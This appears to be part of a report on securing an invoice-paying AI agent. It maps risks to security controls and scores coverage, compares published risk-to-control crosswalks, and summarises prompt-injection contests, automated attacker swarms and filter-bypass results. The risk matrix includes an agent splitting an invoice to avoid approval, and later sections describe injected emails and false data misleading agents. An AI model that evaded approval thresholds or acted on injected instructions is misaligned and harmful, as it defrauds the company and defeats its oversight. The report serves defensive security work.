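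The phone call corresponds to enhancement AC-04(09), which requires human review where software can't make the decision alone. NIST warns that most of AC-04's enhancements are for specialised products that move information between security domains, and that ordinary commercial products generally lack these features. So the company may have to build the rule itself, for instance at one of the hooks that OWASP's Agent Control Standard describes.

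AC-05 refers to the duties of "individuals", so the company has to decide how to apply it to software. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties* gives the usual reason for dividing duties, which is that a dishonest employee would have to collude with at least one other person. This reasoning doesn't apply to two copies of the same model, because an email that fooled one would probably fool the other without any collusion. The second duty should therefore go to a person, or to simple software that doesn't read the email.

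AU-12 only requires the system to produce records. A separate control, AU-06, covers reviewing them, so the company also reviews the log every morning. Without that review, the log would help with step 6 but would not warn anyone during the week before the payment.

Under one of IR-04's enhancements, organisations plan for classes of incidents, which NIST says include malfunctions caused by design errors. The company can therefore use the same procedure to suspend the agent whether a thief misled it or it made its own mistake.

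### Filling in the matrix

The company can now score each control against each risk. A score of 0 means little or no effect, 1 means partial protection and 2 means strong protection. A letter shows the control's function: P for prevent, D for detect, L for limit and R for recover.

The first three rows come from the fraud. A matrix built from one attack would leave out the agent's other risks, so the remaining rows cover a data leak and two errors that involve no attacker.

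| Risk | SI-10 | SI-07 | AC-04 | AC-05 | AC-06 | AU-12 with AU-06 | IR-04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent obeys hidden instructions | 1 P | 0 | 1 L | 1 L | 1 L | 1 D | 1 R |
| A false account number enters memory | 0 | 1 D | 2 P | 0 | 0 | 1 D | 1 R |
| The agent pays the wrong account | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 P | 1 L | 1 D | 1 R |
| The agent emails the supplier list to a stranger | 0 | 0 | 2 P | 0 | 0 | 1 D | 0 |
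| The agent splits an $8,000 invoice to avoid approval | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 D | 0 |
| The agent reads $1,500 as $4,500 and overpays | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 L | 1 D | 1 R |

These scores are judgements about one hypothetical set-up, and each needs a reason. AC-06 gets 1 for payments to the wrong account because a $4,200 fraud is well below the $10,000 balance. IR-04 gets 0 for the leaked list because nobody can take back information that a stranger has read, though a bank may be able to recall a payment.

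The rows describe separate events. The agent might obey hidden instructions that have nothing to do with bank details, or garble an account number without any false entry in its memory. But one fraud can involve all of the first three rows, so the rows are meant for choosing safeguards rather than counting incidents.

### Calculating coverage

Coverage is the share of risks that have at least one strong control:

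Coverage = risks with at least one score of 2 / all risks

Four of the six rows contain a 2, so coverage is about 67%. The two uncovered risks are obeying hidden instructions and misreading an amount.

This figure makes coverage look better than it is because it includes the split invoice, which the company can only detect. The employee who reviews the log wouldn't see the two payments to the same supplier until the next morning. In this case the company owed the supplier the money, so it loses no money by finding out late. The delay would matter more if the employee who approves large payments would have rejected the invoice. If the company counts only risks that it can strongly prevent or limit, coverage falls to 3/6, or 50%.

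To find the control on which the most risks depend, the company can remove one column at a time and calculate coverage again.

| Control removed | Risks that lose their only strong control | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 67% |
| AC-04 | False account number in memory; leaked supplier list | 33% |
| AC-05 | Payment to the wrong account | 50% |
| AU-12 with AU-06 | Split invoice | 50% |
| SI-10, SI-07, AC-06 or IR-04 | None | 67% |

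The company depends most on AC-04. The log has a score in all six rows and AC-04 in only three, but most of the log's scores are partial, so counting rows alone would have given the wrong answer. The company should test the AC-04 rules after every update to the agent and make sure staff still phone suppliers at busy times.

The coverage formula doesn't count partial protection, so the last row of that table doesn't mean the company could drop those four controls. Six of the seven controls partly protect against hidden instructions, yet that risk is rated as uncovered, while a single log review is enough to cover the split invoice. Adding up the scores would not solve this, because six partial safeguards might all miss the same attack.

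Coverage also depends on how finely the company divides the list. If it split the leaked supplier list into separate rows for names, addresses and contracts, AC-04 would cover all three, and coverage would rise to 6/8, or 75%, without any new safeguard. A percentage is therefore hard to interpret without the list behind it, and two percentages are comparable only if they use the same list and scoring rule.

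### Improving the weak rows

The matrix is more useful for finding the next improvement than for producing a percentage. For the misread amount, the company could add the SI-15 control, checking each payment against the purchase order. If that control scored 2, coverage would rise to 5/6, or 83%.

For the split invoice, the company could add dual authorization, AC-03(02), for the invoice as a whole. Only one employee approves large invoices, so the company would need a second approver before it could claim this control. It would then prevent the split instead of detecting it. Coverage would stay at 83% because the row already had a 2, but the stricter figure, which leaves out detection, would rise from 67% to 83%.

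The false account number already has a strong control, but the company might do better to stop keeping bank details in the agent's memory. SI-14(02), Non-persistent Information, lets a system generate information on demand and delete it when it is no longer needed. The agent could look up bank details in a supplier database that it can't change, so a false number in its memory would have no effect on payments. The company would still have to protect the database, which is a more familiar problem.

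None of these controls reliably stops a model from obeying hidden instructions, so the risk register should list that risk as having no strong control. The company can still limit the harm by using the controls in the other rows to stop an agent that obeys a thief from changing bank details, paying new accounts or emailing strangers.

### When two safeguards fail together

A second strong control against the same risk adds less protection if it fails on the same attacks as the first.

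Suppose two safeguards each stop 90% of attempts to change a supplier's bank details. The share of attempts that get past both is:

Share let through = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

If the safeguards fail independently, the second misses 10% of the attempts that reach it, so the share of all attempts that gets through both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If they fail on exactly the same attempts, the second adds nothing because it misses everything the first missed, and the share is 0.1 × 1, or 10%.

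| How the second safeguard does on attempts that the first missed | Attempts that succeed out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Stops 90% of them (independent failures) | 10 |
| Stops half of them | 50 |
| Stops none of them (identical failures) | 100 |

Each safeguard stops 90% of attempts in all three cases, so testing the safeguards separately can't show which case applies. To find out, the company has to run the second safeguard on the attempts that got past the first.

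Two filters that both use language models are likely to share weaknesses. For example, a politely worded request for new bank details may look harmless to both. NIST's enhancement for redundant filters, AC-04(27), defines independence as using different code and separate processes. Its example is two image filters that use different vendors' software. This is a sensible test for ordinary programs, because a bug in one vendor's code is unlikely to appear in the other's. But two filters that use language models from different vendors could pass this test and still let the same fraudulent email through.

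Checks done by people can also fail together. In the example, one employee phones the supplier and a second releases the first payment to a new account. If the second employee looks only for a note that the call took place, they will miss any mistake made during it. The second check would be more independent if the second employee compared the account number with an old bank statement.

Safeguards that work in different ways are less likely to share a weakness. Patil tested a check that uses the wording of a request to judge whether the request still fits the user's original intent. It caught only 3 of 23 requests carefully paraphrased to evade it. Another check compares each action with a list of permitted ones, and rewording a request doesn't change the list.

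But Patil acknowledges that a list of permitted actions can't catch the harmful use of an action on the list. The invoice agent's list allows it to pay an invoice, whoever owns the account. To catch this fraud, the company needs to check the account number itself.

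## Published maps from agent risks to controls

Several organisations have published maps from agent risks to controls, and a company can build its own matrix from them. Some maps start with a list of risks, some with the things an agent can do, and some with a set of controls that a company already follows. A company may therefore choose different safeguards depending on which map it uses.

One way to compare these maps is to look up the same risk in each. Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03 on OWASP's agentic list) is a good choice because an ordinary shortcut can cause it. Suppose whoever set up the invoice agent gave it the login of the employee who approves large invoices. The agent could then approve its own payments above $5,000, and the log would show the employee's name. Such shortcuts may be common. Patil cites a survey of 285 IT and security professionals in which only 23% had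 a formal strategy for agents' identities.

### OWASP's crosswalk to 25 frameworks

The broadest map is OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), published in September, which links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to 25 frameworks. Emmanuel Guilherme Junior's *GenAI Security Crosswalk* (2026), the guide to an April edition, describes 41 vulnerabilities linked to 20 frameworks, with ten vulnerabilities from each of two OWASP top-ten lists and 21 from OWASP's list of data security risks. Guilherme Junior, who leads OWASP's work on data security, created the crosswalk and runs it as an open-source project.

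Each file pairs one risk list with one framework and shows which of the framework's controls address each vulnerability. A company that follows ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, would use the file that pairs it with the agentic list. That file places agents' accounts and credentials under A.8.2, the control on privileged access rights. The file for the CIS Controls, a widely used set of security measures, also treats them as privileged access. Under either mapping, the invoice agent's company would need to guard the agent's login as carefully as an administrator's, and someone who did so would probably notice that the login belongs to an employee.

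Another file covers FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal use. For language models, the file draws on 11 families of SP 800-53 controls, including identification and incident response, which NIST left out of its sample controls for predictive AI. Guilherme Junior calls this an "SP 800-53 AI overlay". The name could mislead people, because the file is the project's own work and NIST hasn't published its overlay for agents.

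Some of the frameworks describe threats rather than controls. The ATLAS file links risks to attackers' techniques. The file for MAESTRO, a threat-modelling method from the Cloud Security Alliance, shows the layer of the system where each risk begins. It traces 52% of the data security risks to the layer that stores and retrieves data. Knowing the layer helps a company decide which team should fix a problem, but the team still has to find a safeguard.

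The review process is better at catching untidy entries than incorrect mappings. When someone proposes a change, software checks for missing sections, broken links and incorrect totals. Another program checks every week for changes to OWASP's lists and the frameworks. Neither program can determine whether a control addresses a risk, so people have to judge that. GenAI Security Crosswalk's *Security Policy* treats an inaccurate mapping, such as a wrong ISO reference, as a security vulnerability that readers can report. That seems right, since a company that relies on an inaccurate mapping may leave a gap in its security, but the policy depends on someone noticing the mistake.

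The project also maps 50 incidents to its entries, some from real attacks and some from research. The incidents are evidence that a risk exists, but they don't show that the linked control would have prevented them.

On the project's website, a user ticks the frameworks a company has implemented, and the site scores the company's coverage and lists the gaps. A score based only on ticks doesn't show how strictly the company applies those frameworks, so the site labels it "self-assessed". The top label, "tool-validated", goes to companies with evidence for at least 20 entries. The April edition had 41 entries, so a company could earn that label with no evidence for 21 of them.

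Anyone using an older copy should also check which version of the risk list it maps. The April edition maps the 2025 list for language models, so a company that looked up a 2026 code such as "LLM06" in it would find controls for the wrong risk.

### A crosswalk for audits and insurance

AIUC-1 is an AI agent standard intended for audits and insurance. One of its six domains covers data and privacy. OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026), published in May, maps the standard to the Agentic Top 10 in both directions. A company that already meets AIUC-1 can see which risks its work addresses, and one that starts with a risk such as ASI03 can find the relevant requirements.

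Mapping in both directions makes gaps easier to find. A risk with no matching requirement may mean that the standard missed something, while a requirement with no matching risk may be unnecessary or a sign that the risk list is too short. But listing a requirement beside a risk doesn't prove that the risk is covered. For instance, a requirement to log an agent's actions is relevant to the borrowed login, but the log would record the wrong name.

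OWASP found eight priority areas where AIUC-1 may need new or expanded requirements. They include agent identity, containment of running agents, monitoring of the system's architecture, proof of where components came from, and controls on data formats.

The identity gap matters most for the borrowed login. AIUC-1 may not require enough evidence that a certified company gives each agent its own account, so an insurer that assumes this could be wrong. Until the standard changes, the insurer could ask the company about it separately. Listing gaps as well as matches makes the crosswalk more useful, because readers can see where they can't rely on a certificate.

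OWASP's larger crosswalk also has a file that maps the Agentic Top 10 to AIUC-1. The two maps are separate publications, so a company should record the codes and which map it used.

### Singapore's route from capabilities to controls

Singapore has a broad governance framework for agents and a much more detailed technical one. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes the broad one, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which came out in January 2026. It lists five types of risk:

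- erroneous actions
- unauthorised actions
- biased or unfair actions
- data breaches
- disruption to connected systems

The Singapore framework sorts risks by the bad outcomes of an agent's malfunction, while the EU AI Act sorts them by severity, from minimal to unacceptable. The Singapore framework recommends four kinds of work: limiting risks in advance, making people accountable, adding technical controls, and helping end users take responsibility. The borrowed login could cause unauthorised actions, and all four kinds of work would help. A board could use these recommendations to assign responsibilities, but an engineer would need more detail.

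The Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework maps agent risks to controls. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) start from an agent's capabilities, meaning the actions it can take on its own. They argue that a list of tools would be a poor starting point because many tools do the same job and one tool can do many jobs, so rules for each tool would soon be inconsistent or out of date. People without technical training can also understand a risk more easily when it comes from an action, such as paying a bill.

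The framework also covers an agent's components (the model, tools, instructions and memory) and its design (how agents connect, what they may access and how people monitor them). Every agent has both, so all agents share a common set of risks, and each capability adds more. Here is how the method would work for the invoice agent, with illustrative scores.

| Step | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|
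| Identify a capability | Business transactions, because the agent pays suppliers |
| Ask how it could fail | The agent makes a mistake, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool malfunctions |
| Name the possible hazard | Fraud, which falls under illegal activities, one of nine categories of hazard |
| Score the risk from 1 to 5 | Impact 4, likelihood 4 |
| Compare it with the company's thresholds | Relevant, if the thresholds are 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood |
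| Adopt or adapt the controls | The agent proposes payments, and a separate program carries them out |

The method can cover the split $8,000 invoice, which NIST's list of attacks can't, because its second step includes an agent's own failures. One risk in the framework is that an agent makes transactions outside its approval thresholds. The separate payment program could add up the two halves of the invoice and request approval.

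ARC gives each control one of three levels: fundamental, standard, or best practice for high-risk systems. It lists "out-of-band" confirmation of transactions, such as phoning the supplier, as best practice. The company using the invoice agent would be unwise to treat this as optional, since the phone call is its best protection against false bank details.

The borrowed login falls under several entries in ARC, which lists overly permissive roles and privilege escalation under the agent's design, and weak authentication and missing role-based access under its tools. The controls include giving agents only the permissions they need and giving each one a unique identity with no shared credentials. The company's mistake is almost exactly what the second control prohibits, so ARC is the most direct of these maps for this problem.

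The levels are less consistent. Limiting the scope of access tokens (digital keys that let software use a service) is rated fundamental, but limiting the agent's own permissions is rated only standard. Human approval for high-impact actions is standard in one entry and fundamental in another that applies to tools. Khoo and colleagues also criticise security frameworks such as OWASP's for relying heavily on human oversight, though human approval is the most common control in their own register, appearing under five risks.

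The thresholds also need care, because a risk has to reach both. In the illustrative case above, a way to lose the company's entire bank balance might score 5 for impact but only 2 for likelihood, and so drop off the list along with trivial problems. A company could avoid this by keeping every risk with the highest impact score, however unlikely.

### Checking the 46 risks and 108 controls

GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, developed the *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* (ARC, 2025). The AI company LatticeFlow hosts an online listing of the framework that gives 46 risks and 108 controls. The risk count matches the register that Khoo and colleagues published. The control count is the number of links between risks and controls, so it includes some of the 88 distinct controls more than once.

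| What the register contains | Number |
|---|---|
| Risks | 46 |
| Links between a risk and a control | 108 |
| Distinct controls | 88 |

Even 88 is a slightly high count of distinct controls, because two of them both limit how many queries an agent can send to other systems at once, and two others both log the system's health and send alerts. A company that reported 108 safeguards based on this register would be counting some of them more than once.

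The links also have no written rationale. One connects weak tool authentication to central log collection. Logs might help staff notice tool misuse, but they don't strengthen authentication, and the control's description is about tracing failures across agents.

The paper's worked examples don't match its risk register. In one example, Khoo and colleagues reduce a research agent's 38 applicable risks to ten relevant ones with 17 controls. Two of the ten, RISK-053 and RISK-054, aren't in the register, which ends at RISK-046. The summary also includes RISK-009 and leaves out RISK-007, while the detailed assessment does the reverse. A second example, a coding agent, has 48 applicable risks, two more than the register contains. The examples probably use an earlier numbering.

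The mistakes would matter to a developer who copied the numbers, but they don't undermine the method. Khoo and colleagues support each risk with a real case or a study. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the framework as a whole.

### Controls divided by role

A map can also start from the controls and specify who should carry them out. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, takes this approach in its AI Controls Matrix, now at version 1.1. It has separate guidance for providers of models, applications and orchestrated services, and separate instructions for implementers and auditors.

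One control requires application providers to hire qualified assessors with AI expertise and keep them separate from the team that builds the system. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to confirm that an assessment happens at least every 12 months, look for records of security testing, and check whether it maps to standards such as SP 800-53.

It also tells them to check whether existing assurance reports covered risks specific to AI. This check would be useful for the borrowed login, because a report might correctly say that the company reviews every employee's access but never mention the agent, whose account is listed as an employee's.

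CoSAI, the industry coalition, maps its risks and controls to four frameworks, including ATLAS and OWASP's list for language models. Its contributors compared the descriptions and matched concepts, then checked the results against published research. CoSAI calls the mapping a "best-effort initial population". More publishers should label their maps this plainly, because readers can't tell from a table of codes whether experts have tested it or one person filled it in.

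### SentinelAgent and the problem of shared codes

SentinelAgent, in which Patil encodes controls as rules for software, has the narrowest starting point: delegation, where one agent hands part of a task to another. In Patil's example, an agent at a benefits agency asks a contractor's agent for medical records, which then go to another agency's agent. If the last agent recommends refusing a claim because of a misread test result, investigators need to know who authorised access to the records and where the mistake began.

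Patil selected every SP 800-53 control that applies to at least one step in this process, such as granting permission or calling a tool. This excluded controls that concern only people or general infrastructure, such as physical access. The 20 selected controls span nine families, and each control has an interpretation for agents. Five of the controls are especially relevant to identity and privilege abuse.

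| Control | How Patil applies it to agents |
|---|---|
| AC-02, Account Management | A registry tracks each agent throughout its life |
| AC-06, Least Privilege | Each part of a task gets the minimum permissions |
| IA-02, user identification | The system verifies the person who starts the task |
| IA-08, identification of outside users | A contractor's agent has its own identity |
| IA-09, service identification | Agents verify one another |

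This is more specific than a bare control number, and Patil turns part of it into a formal rule. If σ₁ is the set of permissions that the first agent holds and σ₂ is the set it passes to the second, then:

σ₂ ⊆ σ₁

The second set must be equal to the first or contained in it, so no agent can pass on more authority than it received. A separate program that isn't a language model checks this before issuing permission.

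The rule stops permissions from growing, but they can still be too broad at the start. SentinelAgent bases the initial permissions on the requester's role. If the requester can approve large invoices, every agent in the chain could receive that permission without breaking the rule. AC-06 has to address overly broad initial permissions separately.

Patil's reading of AC-05, Separation of Duties, is weaker. It requires at least two agents for high-risk operations, which adds little protection if the agents use the same model.

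Patil also maps OWASP's ten agentic risks to SentinelAgent's protections, but six of the ten codes have labels that don't match OWASP's list. The other four labels match or come close.

| Code | OWASP's risk | Patil's label |
|---|---|---|
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Uncontrolled Autonomy |
| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | Cascading Hallucination |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Unsafe Code Generation |
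| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | Identity Spoofing |
| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Inadequate Sandboxing |
| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | Insufficient Logging |

Patil rates coverage of all six as "full". A security team that looked up ASI04 would conclude that SentinelAgent fully protects against compromised components, when the rating is about agents with too much autonomy. Looking up ASI09 would be worse, because the team might stop worrying about agents that talk employees into bad approvals based on a rating for sandboxes.

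The borrowed login example shows the opposite problem. OWASP puts identity and privilege in one entry, ASI03, but Patil puts privilege escalation under ASI03 and identity spoofing under ASI08. Someone who searched Patil's map only for ASI03 would miss the protections against identity spoofing.

A person reading both tables might catch these mistakes, but software that joins the tables by code would not, and such joins are one of the main reasons to have codes. The simplest fix is to store each risk's title and list version beside its code, and have the software reject any link where they don't match OWASP's text.

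The totals are also inconsistent. Patil reports full coverage of nine of the ten risks, but the table has only eight "full" ratings. Memory poisoning is rated "detect and prevent", and goal hijacking "partial". Patil tested the system on 516 scenarios. These tests provide evidence about how well the software enforces its rules, but they can't establish that the labels are right or that the 20 controls are the best ones for a company's risks.

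### Choosing a map

The best map depends mostly on what a person already has. Someone with a new agent and no risk register needs a different map from someone with a certificate to renew.

| Map | Starting point | What it offers on the borrowed login | Most useful to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry framework crosswalk, by OWASP | Four lists of risks | Controls on privileged access in several standards | Security teams that must meet more than one standard |
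| AIUC-1 crosswalk, by OWASP | A list of risks and a standard, in both directions | A warning that the standard may need more on agent identity | Insurers, and customers who ask for certificates |
| Model framework, described in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* | Five types of bad outcome | A place under unauthorised actions | Boards and senior managers |
| ARC, by Khoo and colleagues | What the agent can do | A unique identity for each agent, with no shared credentials | Developers, and teams that review many agents |
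| AI Controls Matrix, by the Cloud Security Alliance | Controls, divided by role | A check on whether earlier audits covered AI | Auditors and suppliers |
| SentinelAgent, by Patil | Delegation between agents | Rules for accounts, identities and permissions | Engineers who connect agents across organisations |

The invoice agent's company could reasonably start with ARC, because ARC has a short list of capabilities and doesn't require security training. If a customer later asked for evidence under ISO 27001, the company could use OWASP's crosswalk to find the relevant controls.

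The company would have to connect the two maps by hand, because ARC uses its own codes. At least four of ARC's risks correspond to parts of ASI03, but none matches it exactly. The company should record why it made each connection, so that the next person doesn't have to guess which part of the risk a control was meant to address.

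## How much frameworks cover, and whether controls hold under attack

A company that has chosen a framework still needs to know how many risks it covers and whether its controls work. Researchers measure coverage by scoring frameworks against a list of threats. They test the controls by attacking agents and counting how often the attacks succeed. A framework can score well on coverage even if nobody has ever attacked an agent that follows it.

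### Scoring 16 frameworks against 193 threats

In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 security and governance frameworks against 193 threats to systems in which several agents work together. They did the work for Crew Scaler, a small organisation applying for nonprofit status, in response to NIST's January request for comments.

The team wrote an 86-chapter technical description of multi-agent systems, then prompted a generative AI model to identify threats in each part, which produced about 1,700 candidates. One professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI did the first review, revising or removing threats that were redundant, wrong or out of scope. The final list has 193 main items in nine categories.

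A model may well produce plausible threats that people would miss, but those threats aren't necessarily common. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their items need not correspond to confirmed vulnerabilities or real attacks, but every item counts equally towards a framework's score. Injection attacks account for only 7 of the 193 items, while non-determinism and data leakage have 34 each. A framework could omit injection and lose less than four percentage points.

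The list also puts NIST at a disadvantage, because the prompts required the model to explain how each threat differed from risks that NIST and others had already documented. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which the team assessed together with the AI 100-2 attack taxonomy, covers 48.7% of the resulting list. That is a reasonable estimate of how well NIST's guidance covers new multi-agent threats, but it doesn't measure coverage of much of what the guidance was written to address.

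### What the 65.3% means

OWASP's agent documents have the highest coverage, at 65.3%. For each threat, a framework gets a score of 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect guidance, or 3 for a direct and specific safeguard. The lowest score is 1, even for threats that a framework doesn't address at all.

Coverage is the share of threats that score 2 or 3. The published percentages imply that OWASP's documents scored 3 on 28 threats, 2 on 98 and 1 on the other 67:

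Coverage = (28 + 98) / 193 = 65.3%

The missing zero doesn't inflate this figure, because a threat that scores 1 counts as uncovered. It does inflate the average scores. A framework that scored 1 on everything would average 1 out of 3, which looks like 33% although the framework covers nothing. This formula puts an average on a scale that starts from zero:

Rescaled average = (average score − 1) / 2

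For OWASP, this gives (1.798 − 1) / 2, or about 40%.

| Framework | Threats that score 2 or 3 | Average score | Rescaled average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's agent documents | 65.3% | 1.798 | 40% |
| Generative AI toolkit from the US Defense Department | 62.2% | 1.668 | 33% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD, a threat model by two Amazon Web Services staff | 62.2% | 1.653 | 33% |

OWASP's two percentages are far apart because most of its coverage is indirect. Its documents give a direct and specific safeguard for only 14.5% of the threats. For someone who wants instructions to follow, that figure is more useful than the 65.3%.

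Averaged across all 16 frameworks, the least covered categories are non-determinism (1.231, or 12% after rescaling) and data leakage (1.340, or 17%). The best covered, memory poisoning, reaches only 29%. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the low score for non-determinism to most frameworks assuming that a system behaves predictably. The same assumption weakens controls such as CM-02, Baseline Configuration.

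The paper's abstract states that no framework covers most of any category, which can't be right. If OWASP covers 65.3% of all the threats, it must cover at least that share of at least one category. The statement may refer to the averages across all the frameworks, which are low in every category.

### How the list changes the result

A product's coverage also depends on which list it is compared with. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from the AI Security Lab at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, describes an agent filter that checks messages for 185 kinds of risk. The lab compared these risks with three OWASP lists.

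| OWASP list | Entries covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 for LLM Applications, 2025 edition | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations* | 8 of 17 | 47% |

The filter examines one message at a time, which keeps it fast and easy to install, so the lab deliberately left out risks that only show up over several messages or across a whole system. The split $8,000 invoice is one of these risks, because each $4,000 payment looks normal by itself.

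On tests built from the lab's own taxonomy, every version of the filter scored at least 94% on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed attacks and false alarms. That score and the 47% coverage figure are both fair descriptions of the product, but a customer who saw only the F1 score wouldn't know that more than half of OWASP's longer catalogue is outside the filter's scope.

Regulations cover agent risks even less completely. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) maps its categories of AI risk to 18 outside frameworks. It finds a "structural governance gap" for AI agents, because the major regulations were written before companies began deploying agents. A company that builds its risk register from regulations alone could therefore miss agent risks, even if it maps those regulations carefully.

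### Testing a risk that seven frameworks cover

Galdon Clavell and colleagues also show that a mapping reveals little about how a system behaves. They link leaks of personal data to entries in seven frameworks, then apply their grading method to published test results for GPT-4-0314, a 2023 model. The model disclosed email addresses in none of the mildest tests, 51% of the harder ones and 84% of the hardest, and all seven links would be correct at any of these rates.

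The average of the three rates is 45%, which describes none of the tests well. Galdon Clavell and colleagues instead grade the model on its worst result, which gives it an E, the lowest grade. That seems right for security, since an attacker can choose the method that works best. Their employer, the auditing company Eticas, keeps most of its other grading thresholds private, so outsiders can check this example more easily than the rest of the method.

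### One attempt or many

Most tests of agents concern prompt injection. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest held that year in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules. Indirect injections succeeded nearly five times as often as direct ones (27.1% against 5.7%). Against a selected set of the attacks, most models failed within ten tries in nearly every test situation.

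Attempts to attack newer models succeeded much less often. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and, usually, hide it from the user in its final reply. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

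The results look much worse when counted by scenario. At least one attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The rate per scenario shows how often a persistent attacker eventually gets through, but the rate per attempt is still useful for judging how hard the attacker has to work.

A simple formula connects the two. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

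1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, a thief who sends the invoice agent 100 emails has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. This assumes the attempts are independent, which real ones aren't, since no attack succeeded in some scenarios and attackers learn from their failures. Still, the calculation shows why a company should limit repeated attempts, for instance by suspending a sender after the first suspicious email.

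The contestants could see the conversation before their attack and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages a real attacker wouldn't normally have. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But that bound only applies to attackers as skilled as the contestants, and later tests used a stronger attacker.

In the contest, attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, also worked against the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Safeguards may therefore fail together, and buying a second filter from a different vendor may add little protection.

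### Automated attackers

By autumn 2026, skilled people were finding it hard to break the best models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks carried over from the human contests worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The Google DeepMind researchers wanted to know whether this meant the problem was solved.

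The automated attacker consisted of 16 AI agents that shared notes and learned from failed attempts. It had up to 320 tries in each of 100 scenarios. Each time, it tried to make the target use a tool unrelated to the user's request, such as one that records health data when the user wanted to book a tutor. The table shows the results for the strongest attacker, which ran on Gemini 4 Argon.

| Target model | Scenarios broken within 150 tries | Scenarios broken within 320 tries |
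|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

These percentages measure the Gemini models alone, because the researchers turned off the defences that Google normally runs around them. They therefore don't estimate how often a deployed product would fail. The researchers also chose harmless actions, because a model might refuse a harmful one even after an injection had fooled it. Such refusals may not protect the invoice agent, since updating a supplier's bank details is a routine task.

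In a smaller test, the researchers left Google's outer defences on. Their method succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries, while an older automated attack succeeded in 2. The scenarios and the attacking model differed from those in the main test, so the results don't show how much protection the outer defences added.

The results depended heavily on the attacker's strength. When three weaker Gemini models attacked Gemini 4 Argon, none broke it in any scenario within 150 tries. A company that tested with one of them would have recorded no failures, while the same test with a newer attacker would have found 13 in 100. The evidence field in a risk register should therefore include the test date, the attacker and the number of tries. The company should also repeat the test when stronger models come out, even if its own agent hasn't changed.

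### What filters miss and what they cost

Many companies put a filter in front of the model to catch prompt injections. In *AutoDojo* (2026), one such filter, PIGuard, reduced the already low success rate of a fixed set of attacks on an agent running on DeepSeek-v4-Pro to zero. When the attacks could adapt, 8.2% succeeded despite the filter, more than the fixed attacks achieved without it. In banking tasks, 13.2% of the adaptive attacks succeeded.

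The filter also made the agent worse at legitimate work. With no attack under way, the agent completed 89.5% of its tasks without the filter and 54.4% with it. If the invoice agent's performance fell by a similar amount, it would go from failing on about one invoice in ten to nearly one in two, and staff would probably switch the filter off. An attack success rate is therefore hard to judge without knowing what share of normal tasks the agent still completes.

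*AutoDojo* also found that attacks succeed more often when the user leaves more decisions to the agent. In banking tasks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate was 66.7% for the most open-ended requests and 13.9% for fully specified ones. More precise instructions are therefore a simple safeguard. For example, "Pay invoice 1042 to the account on file" gives an attacker fewer decisions to influence than "deal with today's invoices".

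Filters that look for instructions may be useless against false data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) compares injected instructions with injected false data in attacks on agents that used GPT-5.2. Injected instructions worked at most 0.7% of the time under every defence. Injected data worked 49.1% of the time before a filter called Llama Prompt Guard 2 was added and 50.0% afterwards. The filter detected none of the 108 pieces of false data.

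A thief who emails the invoice agent a false account number would still have a good chance of success, even though hidden commands have a near-zero success rate. A company that looks only at that rate might wrongly conclude that the agent can safely read strangers' emails. The best defence against a false account number would still be to phone the supplier.

### Limits outside the model

Safeguards that don't depend on the model's judgement do better in the available tests. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) compares defences in a simulation. A combination of guardrails reduced the success rate of a single disguised attempt from 63% to 7%, but always failed eventually against an attacker allowed up to 25 attempts.

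| Defence | Average worst harm after up to 25 attempts | Average worst harm if the attacker controls the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.69 | 10.00 |
| Guardrails on the model's input | 6.69 | 10.00 |
| Policy that software enforces outside the model | 0.23 | 0.69 |

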